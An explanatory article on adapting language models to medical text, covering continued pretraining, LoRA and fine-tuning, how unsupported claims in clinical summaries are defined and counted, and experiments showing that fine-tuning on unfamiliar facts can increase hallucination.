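# Adapting language models to medical text: does it reduce unsupported claims?

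## What does adapting a language model to medicine involve?

Domain adaptation means changing a general language model so that it works better on text from one field. In medicine, that text includes research papers, treatment guidelines, exam questions and the notes that doctors and nurses write about patients. Developers usually take a general model trained on broad text, such as web pages and books, and train it further on medical text. The original is called the base model and the result a medical model. Hospitals and researchers want medical models to summarise records, answer clinical questions and draft notes. In all of these tasks, an unsupported claim, meaning a statement that the given source or the accepted evidence does not back, can harm a patient.

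### Next-word prediction and pretraining

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It learns to do this during pretraining, the long first stage of training. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and uses an algorithm to adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside it) so that this token becomes more probable. Training maximises the sum of log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all positions t. For example, if the text is "the patient has a history of asthma", a model that gives "asthma" a probability of 0.05 incurs a penalty of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. At a probability of 0.20, the penalty is about 1.6. To write, the model picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

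### The routes to adaptation

Continued pretraining applies this same objective to different text. It needs a lot of text but no labels, and it usually changes every weight in the model. In *Me-LLaMA*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the process in more detail than most. They trained the 13- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 129 billion tokens of biomedical papers, clinical notes and general text in the ratio 15:1:4, or roughly 97 billion, 6 billion and 26 billion tokens. They included the general text to help prevent the models from forgetting what they had already learned. Training the 70-billion-weight models took more than 100,000 hours of processor time on A100 chips.

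Forgetting still occurs. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained three general models on 7.3 million German medical web documents and found that the models became worse at following instructions. Merging, which blends the new weights with those of the original model, partly restored this ability, but the adapted models also tended to mix languages and write longer responses.

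Style seems to shift before knowledge does. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, tracked eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, through 18 checkpoints of German medical training. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, compared their free-text answers with those of the unadapted originals. Its preference for the adapted answers reached 90% of the eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions took 3.5 billion to reach the same point. Clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, while factuality kept rising to the end. Only six models allowed a direct comparison of the two speeds, and the difference falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.06), so this is only a tendency. Still, fluent medical prose is poor evidence that the training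 is complete.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs, such as clinical notes and their summaries. The model still predicts one token at a time, but training counts only its predictions of the output tokens, maximising log P(y | x), where x is the input and y is the desired output. Good pairs are expensive when a clinician has to write or check them, so the datasets are far smaller. Xie and colleagues used 214,595 pairs and 8 processors for the second stage of Me-LLaMA, compared with 160 processors for the first. Fine-tuning on pairs that cover many kinds of request, as theirs did, is called instruction tuning. Other developers use pairs for a single task.

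LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper way of running such training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original weight matrix W fixed and learning a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 entries each, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to its base model at the first step. At this rank, the correction can change a layer's output in only eight independent directions out of 4,096. Hu and colleagues argued that adaptation rarely needs more, and on GPT-3 a rank of one or two was enough for their tasks, none of which were medical.

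Developers normally also multiply BA by a constant, α/r. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used rank 8 and α = 32, a factor of 4, to teach a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 to write clinical notes while training under 1% of its weights. The method also saves storage space. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes as one shared model plus a hundred small corrections, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

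In-context learning adapts a model through its prompt, without changing its weights. The user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, say three notes each followed by a good summary, then adds a fourth note, and the model continues the pattern. The effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) points out that this suits medicine, where labelled examples are scarce because experts have to produce them. But in-context learning works best in very large models, and in 2023 using one mostly meant sending text to a company's servers.

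Retrieval, like in-context learning, works through the prompt, but it supplies facts instead of examples. A search step fetches documents, such as a guideline or the patient's earlier notes, and adds them to the prompt so that the model can base its answer on them. Retrieval can be combined with any of the training methods above.

### Adapting to a field and adapting to a task

A language model can be adapted to medicine by training it on the field's literature or on text from the specific task it will later do. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested these approaches separately in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They continued pretraining RoBERTa, a general model of the time, either on a field's text (for biomedicine, 2.68 million full papers) or only on the unlabelled text of a particular task. They then fine-tuned every version on the task's labelled examples.

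On one biomedical task, identifying how a chemical and a protein relate to each other in a research abstract, the model scored 81.9 out of 100 without extra pretraining. Field training raised this to 84.2, task training to 82.6, and the two in sequence to 84.4. On a second task, labelling the role of each sentence in the abstract of a clinical trial, task training did slightly better than field training (87.7 against 87.6). Task training was also nearly 60 times faster than field training on a 500-example version of the trial task.

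The more important result is that adapting a model to one task can make it worse at a similar one. When Gururangan and colleagues trained the model on the text of the trial task and then tested it on the chemical task, it scored 80.4, below the 81.9 of the model with no extra pretraining, even though both tasks use biomedical abstracts. A gain in summarising radiology reports, for instance, therefore does not show that the same model will answer drug questions more accurately, or vice versa.

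### Journal articles and clinical notes

Medical text also comes in different kinds. Authors and editors polish journal articles before publication. Clinicians write notes in a hurry for colleagues who already know the context, and the notes are full of fragments, undefined abbreviations and slips such as "no evidence of evidence of fracture", an example from *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*.

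Much of the text in notes is also copied or comes from templates. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) searched 104 million notes from one American health system for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Half of all words (50.1%) were duplicates, and the share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020. The method catches only exact repetition, so the true figure is probably higher. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* found that clinicians had directly typed only 29.4% of the text in 2018 outpatient notes at an academic medical centre; 14.7% was copied and 55.9% came from templates. Copying can repeat an old error throughout a record, so the error can appear many times in a model's training data.

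In a 2019 study, further training on papers somewhat improved a model's performance on clinical notes. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another in a clinical note. BERT, a general model from Google, was right 77.6% of the time. A version with further training on papers reached 80.8%, and one further trained on papers and then on notes reached 82.7%. The training also affected which words the models associated with each other. In the version further trained only on papers, the nearest neighbours of "discharge" were "admission", "wave" and "sight". After training on notes, all the nearest neighbours related to hospitals.

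Training on medical papers adds less to newer base models, because papers are largely public and may already be in the pretraining text. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, measured how often models continue a passage with 30 consecutive tokens of the original. On abstracts from MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals, Llama 2 did so 0.51% of the time and Meditron, a medical model made from it, 0.50%, which Li and colleagues take as a hint that Llama 2 had already been trained on the abstracts. On intensive-care notes, the rate was 0.10% for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and 15.32% for the 13-billion-weight Me-LLaMA, which had been trained on them. The difference in model size is hardly enough to explain this gap.

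Most open medical models were trained on papers and exam questions, not clinical notes. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) tested medical models from 2023 and 2024 on questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in each prompt. In 56.7% of comparisons, the medical model did significantly worse than its base model.

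### Medical models from 2019 to 2026

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) began this line of work with *BioBERT*, which continued the pretraining of BERT on 18 billion words of biomedical abstracts and articles. Alsentzer and colleagues followed within months with ClinicalBERT, which used about two million intensive care notes from a single hospital. Both models learned by filling in masked words within a text rather than predicting the next word, and researchers used them to label and classify text. Because the models did not write summaries, invented statements were hardly a problem.

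It arose with later models, which write free text. For the models from Meditron to OpenBioLLM, the table draws on descriptions by Jeong and colleagues.

| Medical model | Year | Base model | Added medical material |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 2019 | BERT | Biomedical abstracts and papers |
| ClinicalBERT | 2019 | BERT or BioBERT | Intensive-care notes |
| Meditron | 2023 | Llama 2 | Guidelines and papers |
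| BioMistral | 2024 | Mistral 7B Instruct | Open-access papers |
| Med42-v2 | 2024 | Llama 3 Instruct | Exam questions, instructions, flashcards |
| OpenBioLLM | 2024 | Llama 3 | Undisclosed |
| Me-LLaMA | 2024 | Llama 2 | Papers, notes, instruction pairs |
| MedGemma 1 | 2025 | Gemma 3 | Medical text and images |
| LingSante-3.1-flash | 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash | Mixed medical text |
| MedGemma 2 | 2026 | Gemma 4 | Health records and medical literature |

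"Medical model" covers quite different recipes, then. BioMistral read papers; Med42 practised on questions and answers, including those of the standard tests.

The newest medical models are much stronger. Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the health app Afu, released LingSante in November 2026. Its largest version has 560 billion weights. Faisal (2026), in *Ant Group Open-Sources LingSante, a 560B Medical AI Model*, reports that the company ranks it second only to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on benchmarks of professional medical behaviour. Google released MedGemma 2 on December 3. Hughes (2026), in *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*, reports that it was trained to parse health records and medical literature. Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) reports that it can consult a patient's history and cite the guidelines behind its answer. The small version correctly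 answers 82.3% of the medical licensing questions in MedQA, up from 69.1% for its predecessor.

That rise does not measure the value of medical training, because Google also changed the base model from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. Only a paired comparison, which tests a medical model against its own base model, isolates the effect of the added training.

### Why developers adapt models

Developers most often say they adapt models because general ones lack medical knowledge. Xie and colleagues argue that general models fall short in medicine because they were trained mainly on non-medical text, and that instruction tuning alone cannot fix this. The next most common reason is cost, since a hospital that runs a model thousands of times a day saves money with a smaller one. In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, a model with 220 million weights trained only on clinical notes slightly outperformed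 a general model 3.5 times its size on three tasks involving notes, but did worse than one 13.5 times its size.

Doll and colleagues argue that data-protection rules in practice oblige hospitals to keep patient text on their own machines. Open weights allow this, as Yesil (2026) notes of LingSante in *Ant Group Open-Sources Afu Medical Models*. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) offers Google's model for hospital servers or offline devices. By itself, this is an argument for open models rather than medical ones, since a hospital can host a general open model just as well. But local hardware favours small models, which hold less medical knowledge, and further medical training is supposed to fill that gap.

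Training on patient records creates a privacy risk. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale, the models reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information.

Besides benefits in knowledge, cost and privacy, developers hope that adaptation will reduce hallucinations, the common name for claims a model makes up. A general model that never learned the usual dose of a drug may still produce a number, because some number is always the most probable next token. Further training on medical text should make the right number more probable and reduce guessing. Li and colleagues describe adaptation as already reducing hallucinations. Experiments can test whether models with more medical knowledge make up fewer claims.

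## What counts as an unsupported claim, and how is it counted?

Before counting unsupported claims, researchers have to decide what a claim must agree with. A text is faithful if it agrees with its source, and factual if it is true, whatever the source says. Suppose a patient's notes record a prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner, and nothing else about the drug. A model summarises the notes and adds that warfarin interacts with many antibiotics. The added statement is factual, but it is not faithful because nothing in the notes supports it.

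Conversely, a summary can be faithful to the notes but false when the notes are wrong. This happens if a nurse once recorded a penicillin allergy that the patient does not have, colleagues copied the entry forward for years, and the summary lists it. Language models can also introduce such errors into notes. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added synthetic AI-written notes to older hospital records and had language models summarise the result. Tentative, unsupported diagnoses passed from the added notes into the summaries, and standard metrics did not detect them.

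Studies of summaries mostly measure faithfulness, because a summary can be checked against its source. When a model answers a general medical question, there is no source, so reviewers compare the answer with accepted evidence.

### Contradictions, additions, omissions and overclaims

A contradiction conflicts with the source, as when a summary has "right kidney" where the notes have "left kidney". An addition is something the source does not contain, such as a remark about antibiotics that is not in the notes. Many papers call contradictions intrinsic hallucinations and additions extrinsic hallucinations. Contradicting an accurate record is always an error, but an addition can be true and even useful.

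An omission is relevant information that the summary leaves out. In *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) treat an item as omitted if a medical professional would have included it, so counting omissions takes clinical judgement. An overclaim is broader or more certain than its evidence allows. For example, "possible pneumonia" in the notes becomes "pneumonia" in the summary, or a benefit in one group of trial patients is reported as a benefit for everyone. Reviewers can easily miss overclaims because every noun in the sentence has a match in the source.

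These categories overlap in practice. *CARE* (2026) uses a middle label, "partial", for a claim whose core is sound but whose detail is imprecise. Its judging instructions also class a statement as unsupported if it omits a turning point and so changes the clinical meaning. For example, "Kidney function improved" would count as unsupported if the kidneys recovered for two days and then failed.

Separate scores can still be informative. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise clinical trial records, and one annotator graded 51 outputs on six dimensions from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The models averaged 2.71 on selective reporting, which covers the balance between good and bad findings, but only 1.55 on unsupported claims, even though the prompts explicitly forbade information from outside the record. With a single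 annotator, the exact averages are uncertain, but the gap is large.

A model can avoid unsupported claims by stating very little, so a low rate of them should be interpreted alongside what the model omits. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, reviewers of intensive-care summaries found four hallucinations from GPT-4 and none from ChatGPT or Llama 2. The ChatGPT and Llama 2 summaries were also less complete, so they had fewer statements that could be wrong.

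### The unit of counting

The error rate for the same output depends on what is counted. Suppose a model writes 20 summaries of 25 sentences each, and reviewers find 10 unsupported sentences, spread over 8 of the summaries. The error rate is then 2% of sentences (10 of 500), 40% of summaries (8 of 20), or 0.5 unsupported sentences per summary. If each sentence makes three claims, and only one claim in each unsupported sentence is unsupported, the rate is 0.7% of claims (10 of 1,500).

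The length of the summaries matters as well. If each sentence has a probability p of being unsupported, and errors fall at random, the share of n-sentence summaries with at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sentence independently has a 2% chance of containing an unsupported claim, 40% of 25-sentence summaries and 64% of 50-sentence summaries will contain at least one. A model that writes longer summaries therefore looks worse by this measure even if each sentence is just as reliable. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the share of affected summaries.

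*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* reports hallucination rates by token and by record for 327 nursing records. When the model worked from human transcripts, 2.35% of the generated tokens were hallucinated, and 8.56% of the records contained at least one hallucination. With transcripts from an unadapted speech recogniser, these rates rose to 8.98% and 20%. The poorer transcripts thus nearly quadrupled the token rate but slightly more than doubled the record rate.

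*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives published rates of unsupported claims from 1.47% to 61.6%. The low figure matches *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which clinicians marked 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in generated notes, about 191, as hallucinated. The checklist cites a review of 30 studies for the whole range, but does not identify which study reported 61.6% or what that figure is a percentage of.

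The choice of unit alone could account for the entire range. If 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination and errors fell at random, 31% of 25-sentence summaries would contain at least one, as would about 62% of 65-sentence summaries. Counting only serious errors also lowers the rate. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of the hallucinations they found as major, or roughly 0.65% of sentences. The range is therefore weak evidence of how far apart the best and worst models are. Differences in the task and in the strictness of the checking widen it further.

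### Word overlap

The most common automatic score, ROUGE, compares a generated summary with a reference summary, usually one a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

If the reference is "no evidence of pneumonia on chest x-ray", the output "evidence of pneumonia on chest x-ray" reverses the finding but contains six of the seven reference words, for a ROUGE-1 recall of 86%. Recall is only 43% for "lungs clear on chest x-ray", which contains three of the seven words.

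ROUGE misses invented facts because it compares a summary with a reference summary and never uses the source. Adding an invented sentence does not lower recall, the share of the reference's words that the summary reproduces. It does lower precision, the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference, but a true sentence of the same length that is missing from the reference lowers precision just as much. A summary also scores higher if it repeats an unsupported claim from the reference.

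In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scores with doctors' scores on 180 summaries by six open models and found low correlations. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of meaning instead of exact words, correlated better than the word-matching scores, but neither method checks facts.

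*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* uses reports on the removal of blood clots in stroke patients. The four best models had nearly equal overlap scores, but manual review found that when Mistral 7B stated the number of attempts to remove the clot, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 41% for Gemma 2 9B. A difference in references may partly explain this mismatch, since the overlap scores were based on the radiologists' conclusions and the reviewers used the detailed findings.

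Despite these weaknesses, most early studies used ROUGE. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025), the review that the checklist cites for the range of rates, found that 24 of 30 studies published up to June 2024 used it. Ten of the 30 used automatic scores without any human review.

### Checking claim by claim

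A better method compares the summary with the source itself. Williams did this one sentence at a time, using a small model trained to estimate the probability that one text implies another. A sentence counted as faithful if the estimated probability that the trial record implied it was above 0.5. But a sentence can contain several claims, and a single score cannot show which of them are wrong.

Researchers therefore often split the text further. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (November 2026) prints the prompts for this method. A language model first breaks the summary into "atomic" facts, each making one statement. "She received ceftriaxone 2 g daily for five days" might become three facts: she received ceftriaxone, the dose was 2 g daily, and the course lasted five days. A model is then prompted to compare each fact with the clinical evidence, paying close attention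 to negation, numbers, units and dates. It may accept an unambiguous paraphrase but not a claim that is merely plausible. The rate is the number of unsupported facts divided by the total number of facts. If the notes record a dose of 1 g, one of the three facts about ceftriaxone is unsupported, whereas a count by sentence would mark the whole sentence as wrong.

When the records used as evidence are too long to check at once, the method divides them into chunks and accepts a fact only if a single chunk fully supports it. It would therefore reject a true statement that depends on a date in one chunk and a test result in another.

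Other judging prompts define unsupported claims differently. *AgenticSum* (2026) forbids the judge to use clinical knowledge or common sense. *Averaging Bias* (2026) tells the judge to label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt. *CARE* accepts paraphrase and compression as long as they neither introduce nor distort a clinical fact. Two studies that both report unsupported claims per hundred can therefore be measuring different things.

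### How much inference to allow

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) tested how much the judge's instructions matter. The work comes from Augnito, which makes clinical documentation software. The researchers had an unnamed language model write a visit note for each of 100 anonymised transcripts of doctor-patient conversations from several specialties. The notes followed the standard SOAP format: the patient's account (subjective), the examination (objective), the assessment and the plan.

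Two versions of a model judge then checked every claim in the notes. The literal version marked a claim as hallucinated unless someone had said it in the conversation. The second version also accepted medical paraphrases and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw. It first looked for a match anywhere in the facts of the visit. If it found none, it rejected the claim unless the claim was a reasonable inference or a standard summary phrase. It still had to reject anything that contradicted the conversation and any drug, dose or test with no basis in it. The researchers also gave this version entries from medical dictionaries and lists of drug names.

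The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% with the literal judge, 9.1% with the second judge, and 10.4% with human annotators. The notes and the unit were the same throughout, so changing the judge alone cut the rate by a factor of almost four.

Part of this drop is uncontroversial. The literal judge had rejected "emesis" as a word for vomiting. It had also rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had called the drug by a brand name, Zestril. Even the strict prompt in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* allows unambiguous paraphrase.

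Diagnoses are harder to judge. In the sample visit, a man who takes ibuprofen every day describes burning stomach pain after meals. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for bacteria that cause ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. The generated note lists "peptic ulcer disease", and the second judge accepts it. Vachhani and colleagues argue that a visit note needs a working diagnosis, and that penalising such inferences would push developers towards models that leave out necessary reasoning. But the diagnosis is the doctor's to make, and the note overclaims by the definition above because it states as settled something the doctor was still investigating.

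Some of the other accepted claims are harder to defend. The second judge accepted a suggestion to consider referral to a specialist because guidelines recommend it, although the doctor never suggested it. It also accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, although the transcript contains no vital signs. The sample note also gives the man a "15 pack-year" smoking history. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, but he said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years, not how much.

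So 35.2% is too high as a measure of real errors, but 9.1% may be too low. The 9.1% figure is close to the human one, but this is limited support, because two averages can match even when the judge and the annotators flag different claims. The paper doesn't report claim-by-claim agreement between them, and it thanks one doctor for checking the notes. It also doesn't separate the effect of the new instructions from that of the added dictionaries.

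### Panels of models and expert review

A single model judge can also miss real errors. Vasilev and colleagues tried two small open models, Qwen3-14b and Mistral-small-24b, as judges. Each caught only two of nine hallucinations the doctors had found, and Qwen3-14b gave inflated scores to summaries by a larger Qwen model. Stronger judges may do better. One remedy is a panel of models from different companies that vote independently, so the others can outvote a model that makes an error.

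*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) used such a panel on cancer research. Its authors include employees of Pfizer and of Digital Science, a research software company. Ten models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, wrote scientific summaries of prostate cancer abstracts. The researchers compared these with lay summaries that people had written for a separate set of cancer papers, from the journals *eLife* and *PLOS*.

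Five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 8x7B) extracted 19,646 facts from 226 summaries. They checked each fact against its source summary, to confirm the extraction was accurate, and then against the title and abstract of the original paper. A fact counted as a hallucination if at least three of the five models voted against it.

By this count, 9.6% of the facts in the model-written scientific summaries were unsupported, compared with 40.6% in the human-written lay summaries. The two groups of summaries came from different datasets and had different purposes, so these figures do not show that models are four times as faithful as people. People writing for the public explain what a gene or a treatment is, and these explanations are often true but absent from the abstract. Stenzl and colleagues suggest that added context explains much of the gap. Human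 writers may also have drawn on the full paper, which the panel did not check. In addition, all five judges were among the ten models that wrote the scientific summaries.

The panel's average faithfulness score for the human-written summaries was 61.6%, with higher scores indicating more support. The top of the published range of hallucination rates happens to be the same number, but a hallucination rate measures lack of support.

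To test the panel, GPT-4o altered 1,076 of the facts in three degrees, from subtle changes to outright contradictions. The panel's scores fell as the changes grew more severe, and it mostly caught the contradictions. Human experts also reviewed 631 facts, but they often disagreed with one another. Their agreement on the scientific summaries, measured by a statistic called kappa, was only 0.43. In its simplest form, for two reviewers,

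κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often they agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 claims and agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. Yet only five of the ten claims that each reviewer flagged are the same. At a kappa near 0.43, then, experts can agree on most of a summary and still disagree about which claims are the errors.

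When four of the five models had to accept a fact, the model panel agreed with the experts' combined judgement better than the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.67. This rule matched the experts best among the several voting rules tested. The reported rates of 9.6% and 40.6% used a looser rule that required only three votes. The four-vote rule would have counted more facts as hallucinations in both groups.

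Croxford and colleagues still call human evaluation the gold standard, because reviewers with clinical training can judge whether an inference is sound and whether an error matters. But it is slow and costly, and clinicians have little time for large reviews. Bednarczyk and colleagues found that studies with human review mostly covered between 2 and 50 documents, and that only 4 of 20 reported how well their reviewers agreed.

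## How can training on medical text lower or raise unsupported claims?

Training on medical text changes what a model can recall and how it writes, and either change can remove unsupported claims or add them. The argument that it removes them is based mostly on reasoning about how the training works. Researchers have tested several ways it could add them in controlled experiments, though not always in medical models.

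### Why medical training should help

A model can misstate a patient's notes because it misreads them. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams, Shing and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, in which the notes mention a stillbirth and the doctor's summary has "IUFD", short for intrauterine fetal death. A model trained on medical text containing both terms can treat them as the same event, while one that hasn't seen them may leave the event out or guess what the abbreviation means.

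Training on medical text should also leave a model with fewer gaps in its knowledge to fill with unsupported claims. In the memorisation tests by Li and colleagues, the 7-billion-weight Meditron reproduced 30-token passages of the clinical guidelines it had trained on in 10.48% of cases, against 1.23% for Llama 2. The researchers read 800 longer matches and found 118 passages about drugs, 39 about patient care and 28 about biomedical concepts, but also 192 copies of one website's disclaimer. After later fine-tuning, models still retained up to 87% of the text they had memorised during continued pretraining. The training therefore does store medical facts, along with a lot of boilerplate, but a model that can recite a guideline may still fail to apply it to the right patient.

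Supervised fine-tuning on summaries helps in a different way, by showing the model which facts clinicians include, in what order and at what length. Good examples contain only information from the notes. Vocabulary and form matter most when a model summarises a given source, and stored facts when it answers from memory.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) points out that expert-written answers, which developers prize for their quality, may contain much that is unfamiliar to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the effect of training on unfamiliar answers in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. None of the questions were specifically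 medical.

Before any training, the researchers gave the model each question in ten different prompts. For each prompt, they collected the most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They called a fact highly known if the most probable answer was right for all ten prompts, maybe known if it was right for only some, weakly known if only sampled answers were ever right, and unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They classified 36% of the facts as unknown.

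They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size but different composition, and tested it on separate questions. The training answers didn't help with the test questions, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the model's best point (after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and after 50 passes, when it had learned every training example.

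| Facts in the training data | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, best point | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

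After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known facts wrong. It learned unknown facts slowly, so at its best point it had learned most of the known examples in a mixed dataset and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that stage. The damage came later, and a straight line describes it well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

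K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown examples that it has learned. If the training set contains only unknown examples and the model learns them all, the formula gives an accuracy of 28.6%, fairly close to the measured 25.8%. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training data, where the coefficient for U was smaller, at −3.0. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming company founders.

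The same experiment supports part of the case for adaptation, because fine-tuning can evidently help a model recall facts it has only partly learned. After training on maybe-known facts, the model correctly answered 69.9% of questions about other maybe-known facts, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts.

That study covers one model and one-line answers, and 50 passes is far more than most developers use. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used three passes, mainly on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university, and taught the model about some of them in advance. They then fine-tuned it on questions in which one type of fact, such as degree subjects, concerned only unfamiliar people. Accuracy on that type of fact for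 familiar people fell by more than half, and accuracy on unrelated real-world questions fell too. The harm was smaller when the training questions included some familiar facts of that type. Stopping early therefore does not fully prevent the harm, especially if a medical dataset introduces a whole category of facts at once, such as the doses of a new class of drugs.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested whole paragraphs rather than one-line answers. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on general instructions and varied only which factual claims the training answers contained. When the model could already recall all of those claims, evidence supported 51.8% of the claims in the short biographies it later wrote. The figure fell to 39.5% when half the training claims were unfamiliar, and was about the same (39.1%) when all of them were. Much of the advantage of training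 on familiar claims came from declining to answer. The model trained this way declined to write 214 of 500 biographies, compared with 13 for the model trained on half unfamiliar claims, and it made fewer supported claims in total (2,679 against 4,268).

Researchers disagree about the cause. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model learns a habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence that new facts instead interfere with similar ones the model already knows. They reproduced the effect on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the main experiment, accuracy on familiar facts peaked at 93% and dropped by about 15 points as the model learned new ones. They also taught a model the countries of up to a million made-up places. Accuracy on real places fell by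 as much as 39 points when the places had made-up names like "Bergadena" that resembled real ones, but by at most 4 points when the names were random codes, even though the model learned those places just as completely. A general habit of guessing should have done similar harm in both cases.

However, Kaplan and colleagues scored only facts that the model had known beforehand. A model that had also begun to guess at facts it never knew would not have lost points, so both causes may be at work. If interference is a large part of the problem, drug names are an obvious worry, because many of them differ by only a syllable or two. LoRA gave little protection in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, and at every rank tested, accuracy ended close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The loss was smaller on a realistic set of general instructions, where ordinary fine-tuning left the model 2.6 points below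 its starting accuracy.

The closest medical test comes from Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for three passes, using LoRA, on 5,000 examples drawn at random from medical flashcards and a medical encyclopedia. Its average score on the reasoning part of Med-HALT, a set of medical questions designed to expose hallucination, fell from 34.46 to 18.25. (A higher score is better, and wrong answers lose points.)

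Zhong and colleagues also chose training examples based on what the model already knew. For each question, they sampled ten answers from the unadapted model, then favoured questions whose answers matched the reference or agreed with one another. Training on 5,000 examples chosen for agreement gave a score of 28.11, and choosing for a match with the reference gave 26.50. Three of the four selection methods from other researchers scored between 21 and 23, and the fourth scored 16. Unfamiliar facts seem to explain much of the damage, but not all of it, because even the best selection scored below the unadapted model. The selection also removed low-quality and repetitive examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

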